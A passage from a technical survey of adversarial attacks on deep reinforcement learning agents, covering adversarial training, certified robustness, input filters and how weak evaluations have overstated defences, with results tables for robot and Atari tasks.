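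Training an adversary alongside the agent takes longer than training the agent alone. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, timed several defences on HalfCheetah over the same number of training steps. ATLA took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO, and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long. Sun and colleagues report that PA-ATLA needs fewer steps than ATLA, which would offset some of the extra time. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), neither method has a DQN version because alternating training can require too much computation with DQN.

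### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* introduces WocaR, a method that estimates how badly an attack could turn out instead of training an attacker to find out. A second network learns a worst-case Q-value for each action. Its training target is

y = r + γ · min_{â ∈ A_adv(s′)} Q_worst(s′, â)

where A_adv(s′) is the set of actions an attacker could induce in the next state by altering the observation. The program calculates this set from limits on the network's output, so nobody has to carry out an attack.

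In the earlier example with states A and B, action 3 has an ordinary Q-value of 7 in A but a worst-case value of −18, because the attacker can strike again in B. WocaR trains the agent to prefer actions with high worst-case values, which steers it away from B. It also applies the smoothness penalty more strongly in states where a wrong action is costly, using the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q_worst(s, a)

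In A, where the agent normally earns 10, this weight is 10 − (−18) = 28, so training would strongly favor keeping the agent's action steady there. Andam and colleagues found that the published WocaR code omits this weight. Their own version of WocaR took about as long to train as ATLA, although WocaR needs no extra episodes for an attacker.

Their method, Advis, also needs no second network. It reuses ordinary training episodes and weights each one by how likely it would be under attack. If the agent took a good action with probability 0.5 and an attacker could lower that to 0.4, the step contributes a factor of 0.8. For a bad action, Advis uses the highest probability an attacker could cause. Multiplying the factors over many steps can produce very large or very small weights, so the researchers use short stretches of each episode and raise the perturbation budget gradually.

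### When the robust policy is also the best one

The three-state example suggests that an agent must give up some natural return to become robust. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), however, proves that under what it calls a consistency assumption, the best policy under attack is the same as the best policy without one. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the theory from DQN to PPO and uses a model called the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, in which the attacker may show the agent only observations that have the same best action as the true state.

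Whether it is reasonable to assume that the best action stays the same when observations are altered depends on the task. Changing Pong's pixels by one brightness step leaves the ball visibly where it was, so the best move stays the same. The attacker in the three-state example violates the assumption by showing S2, where the agent should stay, when the agent is in S1 and should leave. The assumption is also hard to meet exactly for robots, because the ideal torque usually changes slightly with every reading.

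Even if the best policy is already robust, ordinary DQN training does not find it, which the 2024 paper attributes to how training measures error. The Bellman error is the gap between a Q-value and its training target. Ordinary training makes this error small on average, which still permits large errors on a few inputs. If a network has an error of 1 on one input in a thousand and no error on the rest, its mean squared error is only 0.001, but an attacker who can produce that input can cause the full error of 1. The paper therefore argues for minimizing the largest error instead, and its CAR-DQN method trains on an approximation of that error.

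### Does robustness cost natural return?

In experiments, the smoothness penalty had mixed effects on natural return. It raised the return in Humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624. With deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another method for continuous actions, it raised the return in Walker2d from 1,870 to 4,540. Zhang and colleagues note that Humanoid, with 376 readings in the version they used, is usually hard to train, so a smoother policy may be easier to learn there. But the same penalty reduced the return in HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 3,632 and in Ant from 5,687 to 4,292.

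*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* tested PPO trained only to maximize its return under the strongest attack. The table gives natural returns and the lowest returns under six attacks, for the median of 17 training runs. BAR-PPO is the paper's proposed remedy.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Trained against the strongest attack | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
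| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attack cut natural returns by 32% to 72%. The researchers accept the theory that a policy can be both robust and optimal, and they attribute the lower returns to how training searches for such a policy. PPO improves a policy through small changes, so it stops where no small change helps. A fragile policy scores very badly under the strongest attack, even if its natural return is high. Training therefore gets stuck at a mediocre robust policy if the changes needed to reach an excellent one would first make it fragile. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor policy from about a third of the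 starting policies.

BAR-PPO keeps ordinary PPO training as part of its objective and uses a milder attacker, which changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible instead of minimizing the agent's return. Its natural return was higher than ordinary PPO's in Hopper and Walker2d and 4% to 7% lower in the other two tasks, so most of the loss in the middle column was avoidable. The exact cause of that loss is less certain, because the toy problem shows only that training can get stuck in this way, and nobody can map all the possible policies of a robot with a large network to confirm that the same thing happens there.

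Tuning also affects the results. When these researchers retrained agents with the older smoothness penalty, the Ant agent had a natural return of 5,367, almost the same as ordinary PPO's, and its lowest return under attack was 2,355. The earlier Ant agent trained with this penalty had a lower natural return, and PA-AD cut its return to −1,296. In HalfCheetah, the retrained agent had a higher natural return than the earlier one (4,780 instead of 3,632) but was less robust, with a lowest return under attack of 1,443 instead of 2,512.

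Andam and colleagues' comparison of six defences shows a similar trade-off. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, WocaR had the highest natural return but the lowest return under the strongest attack. Advis had the best return under attack in all three tasks, but its natural return in Hopper was 2,600, the lowest of the six, compared with 3,555 for the smoothness penalty.

Some loss is unavoidable if the attacker can make two situations that require different actions look alike. But the losses in the robot tasks seem to come at least partly from how the agents were trained, because better methods have recovered much of the natural return at the same perturbation budgets.

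### Limiting the attack during training

Schott and colleagues address the lost learning signal directly by adjusting the attack to the agent's situation. Their reward-preserving attack must leave a fraction α of the achievable return intact:

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Each Q is the best return that a policy adapted to the conditions could achieve. If Q is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 requires an attack that still allows a return of 68. A large perturbation may satisfy this condition in open terrain, but only a small one will on a narrow bridge. The best possible policies are unknown in a large task, so a network estimates the agent's return for perturbations of different sizes, and the program uses these estimates to set the strength of the attack.

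The researchers continued training a trained HalfCheetah agent under such attacks. Agents trained against one fixed size of perturbation did well at that size but much worse at others. Agents trained against random sizes coped with a wider range. Training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than training with random sizes, both at every attack strength tested and without an attack. The evidence is promising but limited, because it comes from one robot with three training runs per setting, and the main tests use a gradient attack that does not plan ahead.

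### Caution during training or caution when acting

Venkatesh and colleagues examined a defence called belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. The agent keeps a set M of true states that fit its past observations and actions, then chooses the action with the best worst case:

a = argmax_a min_{m ∈ M} Q(m, a)

The original method applies this rule both to the training targets and to the agent's choices afterwards. The rule slows each decision, so it would help if pessimistic training were enough by itself. To test this, the researchers trained Q-values in different ways and tried each set with both rules for choosing actions. In the PB-GT variant, the agent practises cautiously under attack but learns from ordinary targets. The table shows average returns over 500 training runs on a 5 × 5 grid. The last column averages each run's lowest result across tests against 21 learned attackers and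 a test with no attack.

| How the Q-values were learned | Rule for choosing actions | No attack | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Highest Q-value | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Highest Q-value | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Best worst case | −687 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Highest Q-value | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Best worst case | −732 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from acting cautiously, and pessimistic training helped further only if the agent also did so. But cautious agents performed very badly when there was no attacker. In a check of 50 runs, about 70% of the pessimistic agent's attack-free episodes reached the 1,000-step limit because the agent kept avoiding a bomb that might have been next to it. In 268 of the 500 runs, this agent scored lowest in the test with no attack.

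The grid exaggerates the problem, since an error of one cell is large on a map five cells wide. On a continuous version with a smaller relative attack budget, the cautious agent averaged 3.7 without an attack, and an ordinary agent averaged 4.1. Under an attack designed for each agent, the cautious agent averaged 2.0 and the ordinary agent −20.8. In the continuous version, the cautious agent needed an exact model of how its actions move it to keep track of its possible states, and a robot outside a simulator would not have such a model. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the cautious rule only when the agent is unsure of its state or its best actions have similar values, but have not tested this.

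## Proving limits on the damage and filtering inputs

Testing an agent against attacks covers only the attacks the tester tried. For example, the smoothness penalty protected the Ant agent fairly well against earlier attacks but not against PA-AD. A certificate is a proof that covers every observation within the perturbation budget, including those no known attack would find.

Attacks and certificates bound an agent's worst-case return from above and below, respectively. If the strongest known attack lowers the return to 40 and a certificate guarantees at least 25, the worst case lies between those values. A wide gap could mean that the attack is weak or that the certified bound is loose.

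### Passing a set of observations through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces each input with an interval, then calculates for each layer the intervals that must contain its values. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes an interval by its centre μ and radius r. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|·r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The radii add up because the attacker can push each input in whichever direction does the most harm. Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, and the program simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

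Suppose a tiny network decides from two readings, x₁ and x₂, whether to move a paddle up or down. (The network is invented.)

| Value | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Q(down) = 2h₁ + h₂ | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 3.1 |
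| Q(up) = 0.5h₁ + h₂ | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 1.15 |

At ε = 0.1, Q(down) is at least 1.4 and Q(up) is at most 0.85, so no attack within the budget can make the agent move up. At ε = 0.2, the proof fails because the two intervals overlap, although the action is still safe. Q(up) could reach 1.15 only if x₂ were both 0.6, to maximize h₁, and 0.2, to maximize h₂. Interval arithmetic does not account for this conflict, and in a deep network such errors can build up from layer to layer.

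Bounding the difference between the Q-values avoids the problem here. Q(down) − Q(up) equals 1.5h₁, which is at least 0.75 when ε = 0.2, so the agent always moves down.

Zhang and colleagues use such differences to certify a DQN's actions. Their bounds are tighter than plain intervals and take a few times as long to compute as an ordinary run of the network. They certified every action in their Pong tests for agents trained with the smoothness penalty.

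An agent can also use the bounds to choose its actions. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent takes the action whose Q-value has the highest lower bound. In the example at ε = 0.2, it would compare lower bounds of 1.0 and 0.25 and move down. Adding this rule to trained DQNs reduced collisions in a navigation task and raised the reward for balancing a pole on a cart when the observations contained attacks or noise. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) calculates similar bounds for agents that avoid radio jamming. But a bound on a Q-value does not guarantee a return, because it limits only the network's estimate, which normally assumes that nobody attacks the later steps.

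### Why certified actions may not certify the return

If every action in an episode is certified, an attack cannot change the agent's actions, so the return stays the same. The Pong result therefore certifies the return, but only for the starting conditions that Zhang and colleagues tested.

One uncertified action invalidates this argument, because a different action leads to states that the tester has not checked. With m possible actions in each of n uncertified states, the tester has mⁿ episodes to follow, which is more than a billion for two actions and 30 states.

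Robots pose a further problem because their actions are continuous, so almost any change to the observation slightly alters the torques. A certificate can bound the change in torque, but researchers must then work out how that change affects the robot's movement and reward, which Zhang and colleagues left unsolved.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, certified returns for small control tasks whose equations of motion are known. Their method, reachability analysis, follows all possible episodes at once:

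1. Start with the set of states the system could be in.
2. Enlarge it by ε to include every observation the attacker could show.
3. Pass this set through the network to enclose every action the agent could take.
4. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state that could follow, and repeat.

The reward in these tasks depends on the distance from a target state s*. If S_t is the set of possible states at step t and the weights w express how much each part of the distance matters, the guaranteed return is

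−Σ_t γᵗ · max_{s ∈ S_t} w·|s − s*|

The calculated sets are usually somewhat too large, and the excess carries over to the next step. The researchers limit it by using zonotopes, which record how values vary together. In the example at ε = 0.2, x₁ + x₂ becomes 0.9 + 0.2β₁ + 0.2β₂ and x₁ − x₂ becomes 0.1 + 0.2β₁ − 0.2β₂, with each β between −1 and 1. Because β₂ has opposite signs in the two expressions, the zonotope excludes the case where both are at their maximum.

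The researchers also trained their agents with DDPG, adding a penalty to the objective on the width of the set of possible actions, the set of possible Q-values or both. This penalizes the effect of the whole range of perturbations instead of one attack.

The networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The main tasks were navigating around an obstacle, balancing a pendulum and flying a simulated quadrotor drone. The researchers trained agents with ε = 0.1 and could verify them against perturbations up to nine times as large as for agents from standard training.

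That factor measures what the software could prove, not how much an attacker could achieve. Smaller sets also make the proof less conservative, so some of the ordinary agents may have been safer than the proofs showed. On the navigation task, one verification tool took 423 seconds to verify the ordinary agent and 2 seconds to verify the set-based one. Two of the four tools could not verify the ordinary agent.

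Certificates matter because agents adversarially trained against a particular attack withstood it better than ordinary agents, but their guaranteed returns were no higher.

The most cautious set-based agents had the best guarantees at large budgets but did worse than ordinary agents at small ones. The drone, for example, reached its target more slowly. The guarantees also hold only if the equations of motion describe the real system correctly.

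These networks are tiny, with only 2,048 weights connecting the two hidden layers, whereas large language models have billions of weights in total. Even the MuJoCo robots are too complicated for current verification tools, so Wendl and colleagues could only test their Hopper agent against noise and a known attack.

### Random noise as a source of guarantees

In randomized smoothing, the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times, averages the resulting Q-values and takes the action with the highest average. If an attack is small, most of the noisy observations could equally well have occurred without it, so the averages cannot change much. The method does not require analysing the network's layers.

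Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, turned this into a certificate for DQNs. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. The action cannot change if the ℓ2 size of the perturbation is below

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. With q₁ = 0.73, q₂ = 0.27 and σ = 0.02, the radius r is about 0.012. Spread evenly over 28,224 inputs, that allows a change of 0.00007 to each, about a fiftieth of a brightness step.

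More noise does not always give a larger radius, because it also brings the averages closer together and can make the agent play badly. Agents tolerated σ up to 1.0 in the Atari game Freeway, but most needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03 in Pong.

Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it can handle larger networks than bound propagation can. But each decision requires many runs of the network, and the guarantee is statistical. The guarantee applies only to the agent that averages over noise, not to the original agent.

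### Bounds on the return from noisy episodes

To bound the return, Wu, Li and colleagues let the agent play many episodes with noise but no attacker. They proved that percentile p of the return under attack is at least as high as percentile p′ of these recorded returns, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε·√H/σ)

and H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the recorded returns. With 400 steps it is only the 2nd percentile, and with 10,000 steps the guarantee is practically worthless.

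In games without randomness, the researchers could instead search through every episode that the certified radii allow. They tested agents from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole, and a simulated highway. In Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small budgets and little noise, while the bounds in Freeway were much better. Some agents that did equally well under PGD attacks had very different guaranteed returns.

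Later, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounded the mean return more directly, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trained agents so that their guarantees cover larger perturbations.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify a score that penalizes variation, so that rare disasters count for more. For an uncertain return X, the score is

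(1/β) · log E[e^{βX}], with β < 0

At β = −0.2, a return that is equally likely to be 0 or 10 scores about 2.8, while a certain return of 5 scores 5.

They tested a spacecraft landing task, the cart and pole, and a decision about when to repair a machine whose wear is a single number between 0 and 10. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the spacecraft, 0.2 for the cart and pole, and 0.5 for the machine. The budget for the whole episode was between 0 and 1, and the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

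Even when the score ignored risk, agents trained to avoid it generally had higher guaranteed scores than ordinary agents, especially at large budgets. In the landing task, making the agent more cautious by moving the training value of β from −0.3 to −0.7 improved the bounds, but they fell at −0.8. The machine task suggests why moderate caution helps. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading is less likely to change its decision.

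The bounds assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that this change can affect everything that follows, but they do not prove that the assumption covers later attacks on their score. Kumar, Levine and Feizi had earlier reduced attacks spread over an episode to attacks that use the whole budget at the first step, but for a different bound.

### Detecting and replacing suspicious observations

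A developer can also check a policy's inputs while it runs, without changing the policy. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, added two networks, a detector and a denoiser, in front of trained robot controllers. The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If any reading differs from the detector's reproduction by more than a threshold, the denoiser replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one.

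The researchers trained the denoiser on recorded observations that they attacked afterwards, so no robot has to fall during training. The table gives the lowest return under four types of attack when the attacker does not know about the defence. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG.

| Robot | ε | TD3, undefended | TD3, defended | PPO, undefended | PPO, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 267 | 2,219 | 217 | 2,615 |
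| Walker2d | 0.1 | 187 | 4,005 | −38 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 1,017 | 8,174 | 274 | 3,765 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −893 | 2,137 | −351 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 0.15 | 420 | 4,042 | 396 | 1,695 |

Without an attack, the defended agents kept at least 91% of their natural return, because the detector rarely raised a false alarm. This defence relies on attacked observations looking different from normal ones, and illusory attacks are designed to avoid that difference. A real but unfamiliar situation could also trigger the detector, and the denoiser might then replace a correct observation with a wrong one.

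Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. These attackers optimized their perturbations against the denoiser and policy together while keeping the detector's error small. The TD3 agent in Ant lost the most, a further 28% of its defended return.

In many cases, however, the return rose, by as much as 63%. The researchers attribute this to the defence's randomness and the difficulty of fooling several networks at once. But an attacker who knows the defence could still use the original attack, so a higher return means that the new search missed perturbations already known to work. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of what a better attacker could do.

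### Overriding the action or correcting the observation

A run-time safety filter needs a limit on how wrong the observations can be. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two such filters for simulated delivery drones. Each drone's PPO policy chooses whether to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. False satellite signals could shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres and the speed by up to 2 metres per second. Both filters first calculate the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the observation.

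The action filter then checks the policy's choice against a safety margin for each nearby drone:

h = d² − 100² + α·(r·v)

Here d is the distance in metres, r and v are the relative position and velocity, and r·v is negative when the drones are approaching each other. If the filter predicts that h will fall below 80% of its current value within a second, it replaces the action with the closest one that meets the condition. The observation filter instead passes the dangerous situation to the policy as its observation, and the policy chooses an action in response.

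Correcting the observations reduced near collisions, in which drones came within 100 metres of each other, from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02. Overriding the actions made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the action filter looking only one second ahead and interrupting manoeuvres that the policy has learned to carry out over many steps.

The action filter can offer a guarantee that does not depend on the policy, whereas the observation filter relies on the policy to react sensibly. But near collisions continued even though the action filter nearly always found an action that met its condition, so its guarantee is only as useful as the safety margin and prediction behind it.

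The observation filter worked well when set for position errors of up to 42 metres. When set for only 6 metres, it gave little protection once the actual error reached 15 metres. The filter's caution also increased near collisions from 2 to 8 per 100 episodes when the signals were accurate.

The simulated attacker made drones seem further apart and hid how fast they were approaching, but did not adapt to the filters. Both filters also assume that each drone's reported heading is correct. Zongo and Wei point out that an attacker who could falsify headings could make a head-on approach look like a crossing and defeat the filter. An attacker who could falsify only positions might instead make distant drones seem close, which could cause the filter to slow traffic without causing a collision.

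## How weak tests have slowed robustness research

A defended agent may keep its return under attack because the defence is good or because the attack is weak, and the published return doesn't show which. Researchers have several times credited the defence, and later attacks showed that much of the credit was undeserved.

### Three defences of the Ant robot

Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, provides the clearest record because researchers kept the budget at ε = 0.15 across papers and attacked earlier agents again. The table combines results from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* and Sun and colleagues. Robust Sarsa, an older attack, pushes the agent towards actions with low estimated Q-values. SA-RL and PA-AD both learn to plan over the episode.

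| Agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the agent trained with the smoothness penalty kept 79% of its natural return. It kept 59% under SA-RL, and its return was negative under PA-AD.

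The ATLA agent's return fell from 3,765 to 220 even though its developers had tested it thoroughly. They trained 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers with different settings against each agent, added 30 versions of Robust Sarsa, and reported the lowest return. But all the SA-RL attackers searched the same way, by choosing a change to each of Ant's 111 readings. That search works poorly when there are many readings, and training more attackers could not make up for this.

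A weak attack can also hide an improvement. PA-ATLA looks slightly worse than ATLA under SA-RL, but it is ahead by more than 2,700 under PA-AD.

PA-ATLA's score of 2,986 also calls for caution, because PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD and the same researchers designed both. In Hopper, their PA-ATLA agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL. ATLA agents, which train against SA-RL, likewise lost more reward to Robust Sarsa than to SA-RL in Walker2d and HalfCheetah. An agent can apparently learn to resist the specific attack it trains against, which makes that attack a poor test of its robustness.

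### Attacks that ignore the defence

Many attacks follow a gradient, and some defences make the gradient useless without making the agent much safer. Suppose a defence rounds each reading, on a scale from 0 to 1, to one of 16 levels, which are about 0.067 apart. A tiny change to a reading usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, FGSM changes nothing, and the agent looks immune. But when a reading is near the boundary between two levels, a tiny change moves the rounded value by the full 0.067. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can then move the agent's input further than they could without the defence.

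An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If the defence rounds readings, the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, then test the result on the rounded reading. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many samples of noise.

Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, measured the difference between weak and strong tests of randomized smoothing. Wu, Li and colleagues had tested smoothed DQN agents in 2021 with ordinary PGD, which computes the gradient without the noise that the agent adds. Sun, Gao and Weng included that noise in their attack, which had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. They tested it on smoothed agents of their own design, in which a second network cleans up each noisy observation.

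| Game | No attack | Ordinary PGD | PGD adapted to the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

In Freeway, ordinary PGD cuts the agent's return by 6%, while the adapted attack cuts it by 81%, so testing with ordinary PGD alone understates the agent's vulnerability. The Pong agent withstood both attacks, so the defence has some value. For smoothed PPO agents, there was no significant difference between adapted and ordinary attacks.

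They also found that when there was no attack, earlier smoothed DQN agents earned much less reward than unsmoothed ones, and under attack they earned no more. Previous research had largely overlooked this problem. The certificates for those agents remain valid.

Adapting the attack does not guarantee a strong test either, since some of the adaptive attacks Xiong and colleagues tried did less harm than the originals.

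### Defences that do more harm than the attack

Mohan and colleagues used their library, RoAd-RL, to compare seven defences under the same conditions. They trained six agents and tested each with one of three attacks or no attack, and with one of the seven defences or no defence, which gives 192 combinations. Each combination covers 600 episodes at budgets from 0 to 0.05. A score of 1 means that the agent's average return over the budgets equals its natural return.

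| Agent and attack | No defence | Averaging the last three observations | Rounding to 16 levels | Clipping outliers | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Landing, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The detector replaces any suspicious observation with the last one that looked normal. With it, the landing DQN scored between −2.02 and −2.03 under all three attacks. The attacks differ in strength, so nearly all of this damage must come from the detector. A spacecraft that keeps receiving an old position is likely to crash even without an attack.

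The paper recommends averaging observations as a consistently strong defense, but averaging lowered the highway SAC agent's score by almost half, even though the attack alone had not lowered it at all. An average of three observations lags by one step, which may matter more in fast traffic.

None of these attacks took the defences into account, because the library computes each perturbation from the policy alone and applies the defence afterwards. The improvements are therefore doubtful, including the rise from 0.59 to 0.75. An attacker who expected averaging could hold the same perturbation for three steps, so that the average contained all of it. The losses are more reliable, because a defence that ruins the agent's own play has failed whether or not the attacker adapts to it.

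### Attacks on agents with a learned world model

*ARB4WM* did test adaptive attacks on agents that learn a world model. Such an agent compresses each picture into an internal state, carries that state forward as memory, and predicts how it will change. An actor network chooses actions based on the internal state, and a critic network estimates the expected return. The benchmark covers four such agents, all variants of a design called Dreamer, on 20 simulated control tasks.

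The researchers gave the attacker five aims: to shift the actor's choice of action, make that choice more random, lower the critic's estimate, distort the internal state, and make the state inferred from the picture disagree with the predicted one. Lowering the critic's estimate did the most harm in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and making the choice of action more random did the most in 28. Shifting the choice of action, which is closest to the usual attack on a policy, did the most in only 12. A tester who used only this attack would have overestimated the agent's robustness in the other 68.

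These counts show which aims make an attack strong, but they are weaker evidence about which component is faulty. The critic guides the actor during training, but only the actor chooses actions in the test, so a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate presumably does its harm through the internal state that both networks use.

The researchers also varied the timing of attacks on four tasks. On a scale where 1 is the benchmark's full score, the most robust agent averaged 0.58 when every frame was open to attack, 0.75 when only the first half of the episode was, and 0.81 when only the second half was. These averages include a random-noise test. The researchers attribute the greater harm from early attacks to errors that persist in the agent's memory. But an early mistake also leaves the robot in a worse position, which would hurt an agent without memory too. The same agent scored 0.94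 when the attacker altered every fourth frame, so three unaltered frames seem to repair most of the damage to its memory. Restoring the agent's correct internal state halfway through an episode would show how much of the effect is due to memory.

Simple filters, such as image compression, recovered part of the lost return when the attacker ignored them and less when the attacker adapted to them. They helped least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, perhaps because filtering blurs the thin pole.

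*WMAttack* (2026) treats the choice of attack as a search problem. It tries different attack types, budgets and schedules, and uses the results to decide what to try next. According to *ARB4WM*, this finds stronger attacks than choosing the settings by hand. Researchers testing image classifiers already have AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs little tuning. Nothing as simple exists for agents, partly because every trial requires running whole episodes.

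### Luck, budgets and incompatible code

Two agents trained in the same way can differ greatly in robustness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* therefore trained 21 agents for each method and task and reported the one with median robustness. If all 21 faced the full set of SA-RL attackers, a single entry in the results required training 2,100 to 4,200 attackers, and few research groups could train that many.

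Robustness also fluctuates during training, so a method could appear better just because its training stopped at a favorable point. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, an ATLA agent in Hopper earned a return of 3,181 after 80% of its training but 2,244 at the end. In Walker2d, the return under attack fell from 1,744 to 739 between 40% and 60% of training, then rose to 3,239.

Attackers vary as well. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trained agents alongside learned adversaries and then tested them against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did not withstand these new adversaries, but agents trained with three generally did.

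Measured robustness also depends on the number of attackers trained. Suppose an agent's returns under different attackers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300. The strongest of 100 attackers would then push the return about 750 below the average. A paper that trains one attacker per agent will therefore report better robustness than a paper that trains 100, even if the agents are identical.

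Budgets and scores are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested their Atari agents with a budget of 1/255, and Sun, Gao and Weng tested theirs with a budget of 0.05, nearly 13 times as large. Mohan and colleagues divide each score by the agent's own natural return, while *ARB4WM* divides by a fixed maximum for the benchmark, so a weak agent that loses nothing under attack scores 1 by the first method and less by the second. Mohan and colleagues add that most researchers write their own attack and evaluation code, which makes published claims hard to reproduce.

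### Changes outside the training budget

A defence can also pass a strong test at the perturbation size it was designed for and fail at a slightly larger one. Korkmaz has argued that adversarial training leaves Atari agents fragile in other ways and can even make them worse.

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), the attacker has no access to the defended agent. Korkmaz computed perturbations on an ordinary double-DQN agent and added them to the observations of an agent trained with the smoothness penalty. On a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the agent's lowest possible score), their impact was 1.00 in Pong, 0.76 in BankHeist and 0.40 in RoadRunner. The impact of random noise never exceeded 0.06.

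The Pong result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who certified every action of their Pong agents against perturbations of up to 1/255 per pixel. Either Korkmaz's perturbation was larger than 1/255 for some pixels, or the agent Korkmaz tested was less robust than the certified ones.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) used changes that require no knowledge of any agent, such as moving the picture by one or two pixels or rotating it by 1.4 to 3 degrees. The table gives their impact on the same scale.

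| Change to the picture | BankHeist, smoothness penalty | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, smoothness penalty | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary agents did just as badly here, and blur harmed them much more. Korkmaz's claim that robust training makes agents *less* robust rests on a further experiment that varied the size of each change. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value ruined the robustly trained agent's performance but barely affected the ordinary one's.

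Defences guarantee robustness only within their perturbation budgets, so these results leave the guarantees intact. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as Korkmaz's settings suggest, adding 3.1 is more than three times a budget of one brightness step, and moving the picture by a pixel can turn a black pixel white. But the limited budget does not explain why the robustly trained agent did worse than an undefended one in the brightness experiment. A camera is also far more likely to encounter a change in the light than a perturbation computed from gradients.

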